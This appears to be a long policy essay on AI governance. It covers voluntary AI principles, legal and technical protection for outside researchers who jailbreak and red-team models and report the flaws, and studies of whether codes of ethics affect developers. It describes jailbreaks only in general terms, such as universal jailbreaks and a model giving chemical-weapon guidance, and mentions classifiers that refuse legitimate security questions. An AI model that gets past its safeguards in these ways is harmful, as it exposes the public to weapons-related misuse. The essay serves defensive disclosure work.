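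1. AI is essential to human progress.
2. Developers should be prudent at the frontier.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. Those with power over AI should have to answer for it.
5. Humans must remain accountable where the stakes are highest.
6. The principles cover the physical world as well as the digital one.
7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
8. People should share its benefits and burdens fairly.
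9. AI should widen the chances of fulfilling work.
10. It should also improve education for the young and the disadvantaged.

The companies helped to draft the principles but did not formally sign them, and they have no duty to report on what they do, according to Freedom Bunker. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis praising the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation", which a sceptic might read as an attempt to draw attention away from regulation. So far, the principles have not displaced an effort to make binding rules. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) reports that the drafters wrote that absolute limits on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems will need international agreement. The British government wants such an agreement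 ready for the G20 summit in November 2027.

The fifth principle is a fair test because it is one of the more concrete ones. Under its supporting text, humans must make any decision to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or liberty, and a ceremonial sign-off is not enough. When AI contributes to the weightiest decisions, the people affected should also be able to appeal to a human, according to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026).

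Suppose a health insurer buys a model from an AI developer. The model reads requests for treatment and recommends which to refuse, and an employee clicks to confirm. Someone would have to settle at least six questions before anyone could tell whether the companies had followed the principle. The answers below are invented.

| Open question | One possible answer |
|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The developer must require human review in its contract, and the insurer must carry it out |
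| Which decisions count? | Any refusal of treatment that a doctor has ordered, or a delay of more than 14 days |
| When is a human decision real? | A clinician sees the full file, can overrule the model alone, and catches at least 80% of planted errors |
| Who finds out? | An outside auditor reads the logs, plants the errors and publishes the results every year |
| Who hears the company's explanation? | A panel that includes doctors and patients |
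| What follows a failure? | The insurer reviews its recent refusals again, and the developer suspends the service until the insurer passes |

The audit includes planted errors because how often an employee agrees with the model doesn't show whether she is checking its recommendations. If she handles 400 in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. She might agree with 99% of them because she clicks without reading or because the model is nearly always right. If the auditor slips in 50 plainly wrong refusals and she stops 45, she is reviewing the recommendations, but if she stops only five, she is approving most of them without a real check.

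People who welcomed the principle could reject any of these answers. The insurer might say that clinicians cost too much, a patients' group might find 80% far too low, and the developer might object that it can't police its customers. The principles do address how the two companies should divide responsibility. As quoted in The National, they state that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The insurer and the developer could both accept that and still disagree about who should pay when a patient goes without treatment.

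## The case for protected testing by outside researchers

Another group cares less about who writes the rules for AI companies than about who can check whether they work. People outside a company have little reason to believe its promises without evidence that it keeps them, and a regulator can't enforce a safety law against a danger that nobody has reported. If only the company tests its models, both the public and regulators have to rely on its own account. This group thinks cooperation should start with letting outside researchers test AI systems and protecting those researchers when they report what they find.

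*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) divides testers into a company's own staff, contractors, and third parties with no contract. Supporters of protected testing mostly have third parties in mind, because a company that chooses its testers can also drop them.

Outside researchers find serious flaws. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that one of them took part in research that found tens to hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, in two of four frontier models. These jailbreaks only combined simple techniques that were already public. The flaws were real, although both authors work for organisations that do safety research and so would benefit from better access.

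However, developers may not fix the flaws that outside researchers find. Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. Even with his contacts, he finds that companies dispute how severe a flaw is, set their own timetable for responding and don't guarantee that they will act.

### Barriers to testing

Anyone who opens an account with an AI company accepts terms of service that usually forbid tests safety researchers want to run, such as trying to get around a model's safeguards. Companies write these terms to deter criminals, but the terms also apply to academics. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) documents such bans at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others.

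A company can enforce its terms by closing accounts. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who showed that its image generator reproduced copyrighted material, and gave no warning or explanation. A suspension may also disrupt a university laboratory's other research, which often depends on the same accounts. The evidence comes from the authors' own experiences and those of colleagues, so it shows that suspensions happen but not how often. There is also no count of the researchers who were too worried to start.

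Two US laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation, and a tester who breaks the terms of service has arguably done that. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Most of the legal threats that Longpre and colleagues cite involve ordinary computer security rather than AI. But in 2024, defending itself against a copyright suit by The New York Times, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

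The government has since reduced some of this risk. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring computer-misuse charges over good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. That policy restrains federal prosecutors but doesn't stop companies from suing. In late 2024 the US Copyright Office stated that common AI research techniques do not violate Section 1201 (Alger, 2024). But researchers who bypass encryption for purposes other than security, such as studying bias, probably still break the law, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*.

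Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten state bills on frontier AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) and found no safe harbour for researchers in any of them. A Michigan bill would require large developers to plan for any cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model". A developer worried about that duty might block a researcher who uses its model to check a system for weaknesses.

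Researchers who accept these risks may still have nowhere to report a flaw. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks, only three accepted reports of them. Companies that excluded AI flaws explained that the model was behaving as expected, that the flaw did no demonstrable harm, or that they couldn't reproduce or repair it.

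Finally, a company may accept the report on condition that the researcher keeps quiet. OpenAI and Anthropic both require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) in their bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) bars accepted testers from discussing a jailbreak outside the programme without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed the flaw.

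### What software security does differently

In ordinary software, coordinated disclosure comes with a deadline. The maker has until an agreed date to write a patch, and the researcher then publishes whether or not the patch is ready, unless both agree to wait. This protects users from early disclosure and prevents the maker from keeping the flaw secret indefinitely. If a flaw affects several companies, the researcher can report it to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled reports since 1988. The center alerts the makers, helps them coordinate their patches and publishes an advisory.

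Many companies also run bug bounties, which pay researchers for valid reports. OpenAI paid rewards for 409 vulnerabilities through its security bounty between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

AI flaws fit this system imperfectly. A programmer can usually fix ordinary software by changing some code, but a jailbreak exploits what a model has learned, so the developer may have to retrain the model or add a classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests and answers. Classifiers also block some harmless requests. Anthropic set the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model to refuse many legitimate security questions so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

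Models can also answer the same request differently each time. Suppose a jailbreak works on one attempt in five. An engineer who tries it three times has about a 51% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and may reject the report. After 20 tries, that chance falls to about 1%. OpenAI's newer Safety Bug Bounty, which covers misuse of its products, requires a behaviour to occur at least half the time, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. A one-in-five flaw would not qualify under that rule, although an attacker who can keep trying would need only five attempts on average.

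The same jailbreak often works on models from several companies, so a researcher who publishes once the first company has a fix may expose the others to attack. Software makers have a similar problem when they share a component, but the CERT Coordination Center helps them coordinate disclosure.

These differences don't apply equally to every flaw. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the non-profit evaluator Transluce treats universal jailbreaks much like software vulnerabilities and generally publishes its findings within 60 days of telling the developer. It decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing findings about behavioural flaws such as flattery or manipulation. Customers might want to know at once that a chatbot flatters its users, and attackers gain little from knowing it.

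### Legal and technical safe harbours

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two separate promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would:

- treat good-faith research as authorised, and not sue over it under the computer-misuse or copyright laws;
- waive the terms of service that forbid the research, for that purpose only;
- state that the researcher acted in good faith if someone else sues.

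In return, the researcher would test only the systems the company had opened to testing, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone and report flaws promptly. She would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The proposal's most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of good faith. A promise not to sue offers little protection if the company can withdraw it by deciding that the researcher meant harm.

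Even a well-drafted promise from a company wouldn't protect a researcher from prosecution, because a company cannot waive the criminal law. In some places it is a crime to generate certain images even as a test, and only governments can make exceptions.

A legal safe harbour also wouldn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account. The second promise, a technical safe harbour, could address this in one of two ways. A trusted university or non-profit could approve researchers in advance and give them access keys that the company could trace to the institution, which would be responsible for any misuse. Or the company could make its own decisions but explain each one, offer an open appeals process, and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. Advance approval takes the decision away from the company, though it would achieve little if the company could choose only friendly institutions.

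The proposal's authors say OpenAI responded to a draft by extending its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, although the scope remained unclear.

### One report for several companies

A safe harbour protects a researcher while she tests, but doesn't get her findings to everyone who needs them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 authors, proposes a plan to address this problem, which Longpre and Appel describe as having three parts.

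Researchers would fill in a standard flaw report that identifies the system, gives the time of the test, explains how to reproduce the flaw and lists the policies it violates. For a flaw in a model's answers, the report would also state how often the bad answer appears. If it appears in 4 of 20 attempts, for example, three good answers are little evidence that the flaw is absent.

Developers would set up disclosure programmes with published rules, legal protection for testers and a way to report anonymously. The programmes would cover safety as well as security, and researchers could follow their reports as the company worked on a fix.

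A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to the affected companies and agencies, set a date for publication and consider requests for more time. It could use tags to decide which reports each recipient gets. In an example from *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), Meta would subscribe to reports tagged with its model Llama 3.3, and government agencies would subscribe to reports about cybersecurity.

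Nobody has built the full centre, but in July 2026 some of the same researchers released a tool that does part of its work. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems to inform the tool's design. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from seven fields to 53. The paper found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect the competitors' systems.

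A user reporting a flaw through FLARE-AI first states whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool directs the user to the proper authorities, because merely possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the user completes six required items, and up to about 30 in all, and the tool can send the finished report to several recipients. Only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports when the tool launched, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). The developers have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

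### What companies offer in 2026

In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* concluded that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside testers. In January 2026, HackerOne, a firm that runs bug bounties for other companies, published an *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* that companies can adopt. It contains the main legal promises that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues wanted, and it covers flaws and "unintended outcomes" beyond ordinary security. But it includes no appeals process for suspended accounts, and it does not specify who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith.

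Anthropic runs its security bounty through HackerOne but uses its own wording. Under its May 2026 policy, Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who, in its "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow the rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues had criticised this kind of clause two years earlier. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, though researchers can report them by email.

The table shows where an outsider could report a jailbreak, based mainly on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's survey of August 2026.

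| Company | Where to report a jailbreak | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Email; a paid programme for biology; an open programme for hacking with Fable 5 | The biology programme requires an NDA, and the hacking programme doesn't pay |
| OpenAI | Private programmes for particular harms, such as biology | Researchers must apply and sign an NDA |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No guarantee of action |
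| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Email | One serious report received only an automatic reply |
| Meta | No route through its vulnerability programme | The programme excludes jailbreaks |

Rich Barton-Cooper sent the report to xAI himself in October 2025. It included redacted evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon.

Anthropic started its open programme after unusual pressure. It released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the US government restricted the model three days later, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic then began accepting reports of hacking-related jailbreaks from anyone, without an NDA. Researchers may tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that this programme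 differs from the biology programme more because of outside pressure than because of the level of danger. They may be right, but instructions for a biological weapon could also stay dangerous much longer than a software flaw that someone can patch.

Anthropic also drafted a common severity scale for these jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It adds up scores for how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which a reviewer may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that offers no more help than existing tools gets 0 whatever its other scores. A shared scale would make it harder for a company to play down a flaw, although the company would still do the scoring unless an outsider did it instead.

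The White House commitments of 2023 did little to settle what a bounty should cover. Wang and colleagues judged the promise on outside reports by whether a company offered bounties, contests or prizes and whether its existing bounties included AI systems, so a company could meet both criteria even if it rejected every jailbreak report.

### One flaw under two sets of rules

Suppose a university biologist finds a way to phrase questions that gets models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to give detailed help with growing a dangerous virus. It works in 12 of 20 attempts. The biologist and the flaw are invented, but the first part of the example uses the rules in force in 2026.

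An outside researcher has probably broken the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI before she reports anything, and any of them could suspend her account. Anthropic's biology programme might pay her up to $35,000 and give her free access to a model for authorised testing, but she must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement to join. OpenAI may have no biology programme open that month. Google lets her mark the answer as unsafe, but its form has no place to explain her method. For xAI, she has to email her report and wait for a reply.

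Signing Anthropic's NDA might also prevent her from warning the other three companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) encourages researchers to report a shared vulnerability to every affected company, but it doesn't cover tests of Anthropic's own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally unclear whether the NDA would allow such warnings, so she would be wise to contact the other companies before she signs. Even if Anthropic fixes the flaw, she needs its permission to publish. If xAI never answers, she has to choose between staying silent and publishing a method that still works.

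Under the proposals, her university would approve the project and give her traceable access. If a company's automatic filter suspended her account anyway, she could appeal and get it back. She would file one report that the method worked on 12 of 20 attempts, and the coordination centre would send it to all four companies on the same day.

Suppose the centre sets a limit of 90 days. Two companies block the method within two weeks, a third asks for another month because its fix also blocks legitimate medical questions, and the fourth does nothing. The centre can grant the extension if the third company is making real progress. When the time is up, the biologist publishes the general weakness and each company's response, but withholds the exact prompts and the models' answers. The fourth company's customers then know that it ignored the warning. The proposals don't force that company to repair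 its model, so a law might still be needed to do that.

### Objections from companies

Companies worry that a safe harbour would shield attackers, since anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be a researcher. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, which they might have to prove in court. Someone who stole data or sold a jailbreak would get no protection. This is a good answer for the legal safe harbour, but a company deciding whether to suspend an account can't wait for a court to rule. Until the biologist files her report, her questions look much like a terrorist's. Approving researchers in advance helps companies tell them apart, though it could exclude unaffiliated people like the artist who tested Midjourney.

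Another worry is that outsiders will leak methods before companies can block them. An NDA reduces this risk. The FLARE-AI paper acknowledges that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would be an obvious target for hackers. FLARE-AI therefore doesn't store reports centrally, but each extra recipient still adds a risk of leaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest narrower NDAs that would keep prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers warn governments and other affected companies and, after a fix or a reasonable delay, describe their work in general terms. Anthropic already accepts time limits when it finds flaws in other people's software. According to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, it aims to share the details after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, or sooner if a patch comes out.

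Google objects that jailbreak programmes are the wrong tool because repairs need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave respond that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even when a repair takes a year, a company can acknowledge the report and tell the researcher what it plans to do.

The work of sorting reports may be the hardest objection to answer, because AI tools now let people produce plausible but worthless reports in bulk. In July 2026 the code-hosting company GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close unproven reports that an AI wrote. A tool that sends one report to many companies could multiply the problem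 unless someone checks the report first. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent clearing house do the checking and that companies fund the bounties, but they don't specify who would pay the experts who check the reports.

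## Does reading a code of ethics change what a developer decides?

Supporters and critics of voluntary guidelines disagree partly about whether reading one changes how people act. If knowing her profession's code leads a developer under deadline pressure to make a better choice, the code is worth having even if no one enforces it. Otherwise, its value has to come from something else, such as enforcement or a later law. The best-known test of this with software developers is a small experiment from 2018, and critics of AI ethics have drawn larger conclusions from it than its data support.

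### The ACM experiment

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics. They recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course, who earned extra credit, and paid a survey company to find 105 US professionals with at least five years' experience.

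All the participants imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups. One group (29 students and 49 professionals) read that the ACM's code was the backbone of the company's culture. They saw a short version of the code and could open the full text in another tab. The control group (34 students and 56 professionals) read only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture.

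Everyone then read 11 vignettes, which are short descriptions of a dilemma, and for each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Seven vignettes came from questions that programmers had posted on an advice forum, such as how much user data to collect or whether to report a problem. The other four came from an older study of business students. Where possible, the researchers picked dilemmas that had divided a small pilot group, because people don't need a code to answer easy questions.

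McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two groups on any vignette, among either students or professionals. They compared the groups' answers to each vignette with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks everyone's answers together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher, and applied a Benjamini-Hochberg correction to limit false positives from running many tests. The result was the same when they dropped two students who had apparently not looked at the code for long.

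Participants in the control group had also just been told that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment compared the text of a code with a general appeal to behave well. It didn't test either against saying nothing. A company that never mentions ethics might therefore gain something from adopting a code, even if a one-sentence message from management would help just as much.

### How large an effect the study could have missed

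When a study finds no significant difference, the code may have had no effect, or the study may have been too small to detect one. If about half of each group would pick a given answer, the standard error of the gap between groups of 49 and 56 professionals is √(0.25/49 + 0.25/56), or 9.8 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the usual 5% level, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 27 points for the professionals and about 35 points for the students.

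The correction for multiple tests raises these figures further. Running 11 independent tests at the 5% level gives a 43% chance of at least one false alarm, so McNamara and colleagues were right to adjust. But if the code had affected only one vignette, that vignette would have needed a p-value below about 0.0045 instead of 0.05. The gap required among professionals would then have been about 36 percentage points, a larger effect than most people would expect from reading a page of principles.

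The published counts show how much uncertainty remains. The table shows how many professionals chose option A, the first of the two actions, on five of the vignettes. Option A is not always the less ethical choice, and the intervals are not adjusted for the number of vignettes.

| Vignette | With the code | Control group | Gap (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 35 of 49 (71%) | 28 of 56 (50%) | +21 | +3 to +40 |
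| Responsibility to report | 35 of 49 (71%) | 33 of 56 (59%) | +12 | −6 to +31 |
| Software that evades a test | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) | +5 | −13 to +24 |
| Taking company data home | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) | −1 | −12 to +11 |
| User data collection | 15 of 49 (31%) | 22 of 56 (39%) | −9 | −27 to +9 |

On user data, the results are consistent with the code reducing the share of developers who choose option A by a quarter of the group, having no effect, or increasing it slightly. The students leaned the same way as the professionals (8 of 29 chose option A with the code, 15 of 34 without). In the two groups combined, the share choosing option A was about 12 points lower with the code, with an interval from −26 to +3. This is only a hint of an effect, because a search through 11 vignettes is likely to turn up some pattern by chance.

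In the intellectual property vignette, the gap among professionals has a p-value of about 0.02, which would normally count as significant on its own. But it fails the corrected threshold, and there was almost no gap among students (45% with the code and 47% without). The difference among professionals is probably due to chance, though a larger study should check it.

The vignette about taking data home is the closest to an AI company's worry about staff copying model weights. Of the 63 students, 59 said they would rather stay late at the office than take the data home, which left little room for a code of ethics to improve their answers.

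McNamara and colleagues would almost certainly have noticed if reading the code had shifted answers by 30 points or more on most of the vignettes, so their experiment is strong evidence against an effect that large. They could easily have missed a shift of five or ten points, which would still be worth having, since showing people a code takes almost no effort.

The study also measured what people said they would do after one reading. It did not test a code that a company teaches repeatedly, discusses in meetings or enforces. At least 39 of the 105 professionals already knew that the ACM had a code, so some of the control group may have absorbed its ideas years earlier.

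Later writers have often left out these limits. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* lists the experiment among evidence that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. Even the headline of NC State's press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers* (2018), overstates the finding. Emerson Murphy-Hill describes the result more accurately in the same release, saying that "we were unable to find any effect".

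### The students who remembered Volkswagen

One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's diesel cars detected inspections and polluted less during them. After the questionnaire, participants could mention any news stories they had recognised. Nineteen students named the scandal, and none of them had agreed to write the cheating software. Of the other 44 students, 12 (27%) had agreed. The difference had a p-value of 0.013.

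McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might learn more from seeing what happened after a decision like theirs than from reading principles. That would fit the way medicine learned from its scandals. But the researchers didn't control which students knew about the Volkswagen emissions scandal, and students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways, such as how much they care about the environment.

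The timing of the question is also a problem, because participants named the stories after they had responded to the dilemma, and a student who had just agreed to build the software might not have wanted to bring up Volkswagen. Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned it, although many more must have heard of a scandal that had cost the company $30 billion. The question therefore measured who thought to mention the scandal, which is only loosely related to who knew about it. A researcher could easily settle whether knowing about the scandal changes decisions by giving half the participants a one-page account of it before they see a different dilemma.

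Forty-two of the 105 professionals chose to build the software in this vignette, which suggests that they were not simply giving the answers that made them look good.

### Other experiments and surveys

The ACM experiment was a conceptual replication of an earlier study, testing the same idea on different people with different materials. That study, *Can corporate codes of ethics influence behavior?* (Cleek and Leonard, 1998), gave 150 business students seven scenarios and concluded that corporate codes did not influence their decisions. Two null results are stronger evidence than one, but both rely on short questionnaires about imaginary jobs.

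Other business research is more encouraging. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies, including a 1979 laboratory experiment by Hegarty and Sims, that found fewer unethical choices in simulated decisions when there was a code. They cite two that found no significant effect, including Cleek and Leonard's. This count can mislead because journals tend to prefer positive results, but it makes it hard to claim that research has shown codes to be useless.

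The kind of code may explain some of the disagreement. *Ethical codes of conduct and organizational context* (2001) found that people in organisations with a corporate code perceived less wrongdoing around them, but found no such difference for professional codes. People were no more likely to report what they saw under either kind. An employer, unlike a professional society, can promote or dismiss the people who read its code. That would fit the meta-analysis Mittelstadt cites, in which codes worked only where organisations enforced them. However, the 2001 study shows only a correlation, and well-run organisations may be more likely to write codes.

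Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment that was closer to real work. In *Biased Programmers?*, they asked roughly 400 AI engineers to build an algorithm that predicts people's mathematical ability from the kind of information on a job application. About four-fifths of the engineers were taking a machine learning course, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. The researchers then ran each algorithm on 20,000 new people whose true scores they knew. They also tested it on pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender.

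Cowgill and colleagues assigned the engineers at random to four conditions:

- training data that represented the population poorly, as real data often do;
- better training data without that flaw;
- the flawed data, plus a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased;
- the flawed data, plus the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for the flaw.

The reminder made the algorithms more accurate, mainly by making their errors less erratic. It did little to reduce bias, which was what it warned about. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most did not follow its advice and ended up with worse algorithms than those who had received only the reminder. Better data helped most, and about a third of that benefit came from the engineers themselves, who worked longer and responded more to incentives when the data were good.

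This is the best available evidence that a few words can change what AI engineers produce, and it is based on their work rather than their stated intentions. It also suggests that more detailed guidance can backfire if people don't understand it. But a reminder about one technical problem is much narrower than a code of ethics. Students competing for a grade also don't have managers asking them to release a product early.

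Ethics teaching may have a similar problem to codes. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) describes research by Hedayati-Mehdiabadi on students in a computing ethics course at a small US university. When making decisions, few of the students in the study drew on the ethical theories they had learned.

Researchers have run few experiments of any kind on people who work on AI in companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of this group, published up to August 2025, and finds only two that used controlled experiments. Most relied on interviews. The review also finds little research on generative AI and calls for studies inside frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose staff may work under different pressures.

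The field's largest unplanned test of this question began in 2020, when NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required researchers to include a statement on the wider impact of their work. The following year it replaced the statement with a checklist. Writing a statement requires more of researchers than reading a code does, but the rule applied to every submission at once, so there was no comparison group. The statements can show what researchers were willing to write about, but not whether the requirement led anyone to drop or change a project. Most researchers also wrote them for a finished paper, after they had made the important choices.

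### Who can act on a concern

Someone else may overrule a developer's decision at work, whereas a participant's choice in a questionnaire is final. McNamara and colleagues note that software engineers at Volkswagen objected to the cheating devices, but to management and not to the authorities. Those engineers apparently didn't need a code of ethics to recognize that something was wrong.

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, found the same problem more widely, among 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees on five continents, many of them outside the big technology companies. Software engineers described concerns they could not resolve because they feared for their position or because their organisation rewarded something else. Even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't act. Widder and colleagues conclude that engineers need the collective power to solve ethical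 problems as well as help in recognising them.

More than half of the 421 developers surveyed by researchers in Oslo in 2024 had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). Deadlines seem to be one cause. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 14 of the 22 software practitioners who prioritized meeting a release date said this priority interfered with ethical considerations. People who put quality first reported significantly less interference.

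Companies have responded to such concerns by hiring specialists in AI ethics. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who did this work at 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019. Eleven did it in their own time. Most described employers that acted only under outside pressure, especially from the press. Some got people in meetings to listen by asking what would happen if ProPublica found out about a problem.

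Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, call these employees "ethics entrepreneurs", because they have to win support for each change through persuasion and personal contacts. The 25 people they interviewed, most of them current or former ethics workers, described three obstacles:

- **Product launches.** Product managers controlled time and money, and teams often asked for an ethics review when the model was already trained. By then, a serious change would delay the launch.
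- **Metrics.** Companies judged teams on numbers such as revenue or monthly users. An intern who wanted to slow down a product that relied on engagement had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving it alone, and he never found proof that strong.
- **Reorganisations.** Companies kept rearranging their teams, which broke up the relationships that the work depended on. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

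A code of ethics might help an ethics worker explain her concern, but it would not give her the authority to postpone a launch. One interviewee left a company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to have to blow the whistle and saw no protection for doing so. The risk was often greater for people from marginalised backgrounds.

Interviews like these can't show how common the obstacles are. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Frustrated employees may have been more eager to talk, while those with the worst experiences may have been too worried to. Still, a review by Deng and colleagues found much the same pattern. More than 120 of the 161 studies they reviewed mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft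 Research, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the industry's failings.

### When principles do seem to help

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people working on AI ethics in US companies and found that they could still get products changed by presenting a concern as a matter of quality or of preparing for regulation. Problems that fitted neither description tended to go unaddressed. It is easier to argue in these terms against a biased feature that also makes a product less accurate than against a product that works perfectly but should not exist.

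Written rules inside a company may help too. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), including Mittelstadt, the critic of AI principles, interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product roles about their use of generative AI. People whose organisations had AI principles were more likely to report each of eight responsible practices, from protecting private data to testing for bias. So were people whose organisations had a policy on generative AI or a commitment from leaders.

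The strongest link was between having a policy and adversarial testing, which includes red-teaming, with an odds ratio of 14.4. Smith and colleagues describe some practices as up to 14 times more likely, but an odds ratio compares odds, not probabilities. If 5% of people without a policy do such testing, their odds are 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 14.4 gives a probability of about 43%, which is less than nine times as high. That would still be a large effect if the policy caused it, but companies that already care about safety probably write more policies and do more testing. The respondents also described their own behaviour, and may have wanted to appear responsible.

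Smith and colleagues found that people could do easy things alone, such as asking about a model's limitations, while audits and bias tests depended more on support from the organisation. The most common difficulty, reported by 77% of respondents, was that nobody had made clear what responsibility meant. A good guideline could clarify this. The interviewees saw themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards that their leaders set, not as gatekeepers who decide alone whether a product goes ahead. If they are right, a code written for individual professionals addresses people who are slightly too junior.

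Other research gives some support to this more hopeful view. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners in several studies first realised that responsible AI mattered when their employers introduced internal policies. In one study, users of a Google design guidebook said it had revealed risks to customers that they had overlooked. Guidelines can evidently inform people who want to do good work, but that is different from persuading people who don't.

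### An experiment that could settle the question

A more decisive experiment would take place inside several AI companies and observe real work, as Cowgill and colleagues did with programming. It should assign whole teams at random, because colleagues talk to one another and a code given to one member would soon reach the rest. Teams could work under one of four conditions:

| Condition | What the team receives |
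|---|---|
| No change | Nothing new |
| Appeal | A message from management that ethics matters |
| Code | The same message, plus a code with examples from the team's own work |
| Code and authority | All of that, plus the right of any member to pause a release for a week's review, with written protection against retaliation |

Comparing the appeal teams with the code teams would show what the code's text adds, which the ACM experiment tried to measure. Teams with no change would provide the baseline that the experiment's control group did not. If the code helped only when it came with authority, that would support the workplace researchers' view that power is the main obstacle. A benefit from the code alone would show critics that unenforced guidelines can change decisions.

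Over six months, the researchers would plant problems in ordinary tasks. One developer might receive a dataset containing personal information that the company has no permission to use, and another might receive a safety report based on tests of the wrong version of a model. The researchers would record separately whether each developer noticed the problem, reported it and got it fixed, because a code might help developers notice problems without making them more willing to report them. The researchers would remove each problem before it could affect a user. Staff would agree beforehand to take part in a study with planted problems, without knowing what the problems would be or when they would appear.

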